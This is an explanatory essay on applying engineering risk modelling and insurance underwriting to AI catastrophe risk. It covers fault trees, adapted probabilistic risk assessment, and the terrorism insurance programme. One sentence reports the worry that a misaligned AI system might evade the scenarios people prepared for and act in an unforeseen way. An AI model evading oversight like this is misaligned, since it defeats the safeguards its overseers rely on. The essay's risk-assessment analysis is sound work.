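Engineers can estimate the odds of some disasters that have never happened, because they know how often the parts fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the standard tools engineers use. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to its causes. Causes meet at an "and" gate if all of them must occur, and at an "or" gate if any one is enough. An event tree starts with a first fault and works forwards, splitting at each safety barrier into one branch where the barrier works and one where it fails.

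Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear reactor loses its cooling if mains power and backup power both fail. The backup consists of two generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. They share a fuel tank, which is contaminated one time in 1,000. The fault tree gives:

- Both generators fail to start: 1/100 × 1/100 = 0.01%
- The backup fails for either reason: 0.01% + 0.1% = about 0.11%
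- Mains power fails once in ten years, so the reactor loses cooling with a chance of 0.1 × 0.11% = 0.011% a year

An event tree continues from there. If the crew restores power in time in nine cases out of ten, and the containment building holds in 19 of every 20 remaining cases, the chance of a radioactive release is 0.011% × 0.1 × 0.05, or about once in 1.8 million years. No operator could learn that figure from experience. The fault tree also shows where to spend money. The shared tank causes about nine-tenths of backup failures, so a second tank would help far more than a third generator.

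Aviation relies on similar reasoning. Some of its safety standards require the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour, and a single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for 114,000 years to complete a billion hours.

These trees belong to a wider method called probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo space programme. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why the method doesn't transfer directly to AI. Nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can with a power station. Developers also keep changing the model through further training, and a capable model might fail in a way that nobody had included in the tree.

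Their adapted version starts with a list of hazards, organised by what an AI system can do, what it knows, which tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. Assessors take one item at a time, suppose it is as strong as it could plausibly become, and look for harms it would make possible. They trace each path to its consequences and record their assumptions. They then rate likelihood and severity in broad bands, because no data would support a precise probability. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

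Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This addresses a weakness in dark speculation, whose writers may keep inventing dramatic disasters that resemble ones they already know. A structured list of hazards would make them consider less dramatic possibilities. Dark speculation could in turn help with a weakness in the workbook, whose users can both write the scenarios and choose the odds, and some of them will work for the company whose model they are assessing. It may be best to give the hazard list to the scenario writers and the broad bands to independent underwriters.

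Touzet and colleagues looked at five safety-critical industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) and found that all of them set fixed requirements for unacceptable events as well as estimating odds. AI developers can't yet offer equally firm guarantees, because they don't understand their models well enough to prove what the models will never do. Developers therefore have to rely more on estimates of probability and loss than nuclear plants do, even though nuclear plants have much better evidence for such estimates.

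### Why writers should not set the odds

Someone who has written a convincing disaster scenario is poorly placed to judge its probability, because the detail that persuades readers can also persuade the writer, who may want the work to matter. An underwriter with no stake in the scenario can call it far-fetched. Carpenter and colleagues expect that separating the writing of scenarios from the estimating of their odds will both calm exaggerated fears and expose neglected dangers.

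Their mathematical case for the calming effect assumes that underwriters make smaller errors about larger disasters. The opposite seems at least as likely, since underwriters have the least experience with the largest disasters.

Separating the two groups also doesn't make the underwriters independent of one another. They all read the same scenario, so if the writers wrongly assume that a safeguard would fail, every estimate may include that mistake. Shared software could also lead underwriters to make the same mistakes. The analytics company Moody's is developing a tool to help insurers with the terrorism exercise, according to Carpenter and colleagues.

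The Treasury's scenarios also specify an exact place, which helps insurers work out which policies would pay but makes each scenario less probable. If a type of attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and is equally likely in each of 100 cities, the chance for any one city is 1 in 100,000. An agency that added up only the scenarios it had written would badly underestimate the total risk. If it asked for the probability of the whole type instead, it would have to make sure that no two scenarios covered the same type, or it would count the risk twice. The agency therefore needs to ask underwriters for both the loss in the exact scenario and the probability of anything similar.

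Researchers could use smaller events to test whether odds are more accurate when someone other than the scenario's writer estimates them. They could ask scenario writers and outside underwriters for the odds of, say, 50 different computer outages in the coming year, and then compare both sets of answers with what happened.

### Pricing a disaster with no record

Carpenter's best evidence that underwriters can handle unfamiliar risks is the growth of terrorism insurance since 2001. According to the U.S. Treasury, insurers earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, not counting insurers owned by the businesses they cover. The federal terrorism insurance programme has never had to pay a claim (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill*, 2026).

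A market can grow without anyone learning whether its prices are right. Premiums of $64 billion over 23 years come to about $2.8 billion a year. Ignoring running costs and the government's share, that would be a fair price if an attack costing $100 billion had a 2.8% chance of happening each year. The chance of no such attack in 23 years would then be 52%. If the risk were a quarter as high, that chance would be 85%. The absence of such an attack is consistent with either risk, but at the lower one customers would have paid four times the fair price.

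The programme also sets a $100 billion annual limit on what insurers and the government together must pay. Underwriters have therefore never had to price the part of a loss above that limit, and a large-scale crisis could cost ten times as much. Liability claims are hard to estimate even below the limit. The Treasury has asked about them only once, because insurers can't easily predict who would sue whom after an attack. They made up an estimated 12% of the losses from September 11 and could be a larger share after a disaster involving an AI company's product.

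Many insurers are reluctant to cover AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends independent checks on AI systems, to turn underwriting "from guesswork into engineering", and a government backstop for catastrophic losses. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) doubts that the terrorism programme suits even cyber risk. It told the Treasury that the programme was not designed for that risk, and it wants a separate federal scheme.

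Carpenter and colleagues reply that much of the damage from an AI catastrophe would be familiar. An epidemic or a blackout costs about the same whether or not AI helped to cause it. This is a good answer about losses, for which insurers have relevant data and skills, but a poor one about probability, which AI is most likely to change. Experts on the subject also have trouble estimating probability. In the laboratory trial, both biologists and forecasters overestimated novices' success. A first version of the scheme might do better to ask underwriters for the losses and take the probabilities from forecasters whose past accuracy is known.

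### Still a proposal

Nobody appears to have tried the full scheme on AI. In August 2026, Carpenter and colleagues were still urging the US government to start one. Organisations such as RAND already run war games about AI disasters, but these don't regularly produce estimates of the total loss. Lloyd's has its own disaster scenarios, and 57 underwriting firms took part in 2023. The Treasury's exercise is much larger, with an estimated 700 or more insurers in 2017, because the government can compel them to answer.

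A trial would be cheap, since the whole terrorism programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year. But an AI programme would need to examine scenarios faster than the Treasury's rate of one a year, because AI can change a great deal in that time. At that rate, a programme that began in 2027 would have examined only ten scenarios by the end of 2036.

As with a pre-mortem, the agency would have to weigh the benefit of outside scrutiny against the risk of helping attackers. Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system might avoid the actions people had prepared for and take one nobody had imagined. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, though fewer people could then check them.

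### How to use a rough number

Most of the $1.25 billion in the invented example depends on one guess, the chance of the $2 trillion event. If that chance could be ten times higher or lower than the underwriters think, the total could be anywhere from $350 million to $10.25 billion a year. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially when they look exact. They recommend showing the uncertainty, ideally with curves that show different experts' estimates of the chance of losses above each size. An official could then see whether the experts disagree about every scenario or only about one.

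Those curves would still leave out some uncertainty. The basic model treats catastrophes as independent, but attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new weakness. The total also excludes any catastrophe the scenario writers failed to imagine. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the risks they have left out. The agency could check for such gaps by comparing each year's serious AI incidents with the existing scenarios. If 20 out of 25 incidents resembled none of them, the agency would know that its total was missing a great deal.

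A rough estimate can still be good enough for a particular decision. Carpenter's team wants scenarios to include a turning point, where a different action would have prevented the disaster, so that underwriters can also estimate the loss with that action in place. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would halve the chance of the $2 trillion event. On the underwriters' figures, it would prevent $500 million in expected losses a year. It would still pay for itself if they had overestimated the event's probability by a factor of five, but not by a factor of ten. The official deciding on the safeguard therefore needs only good reason to believe that the probability is above 1 in 10,000 a year.
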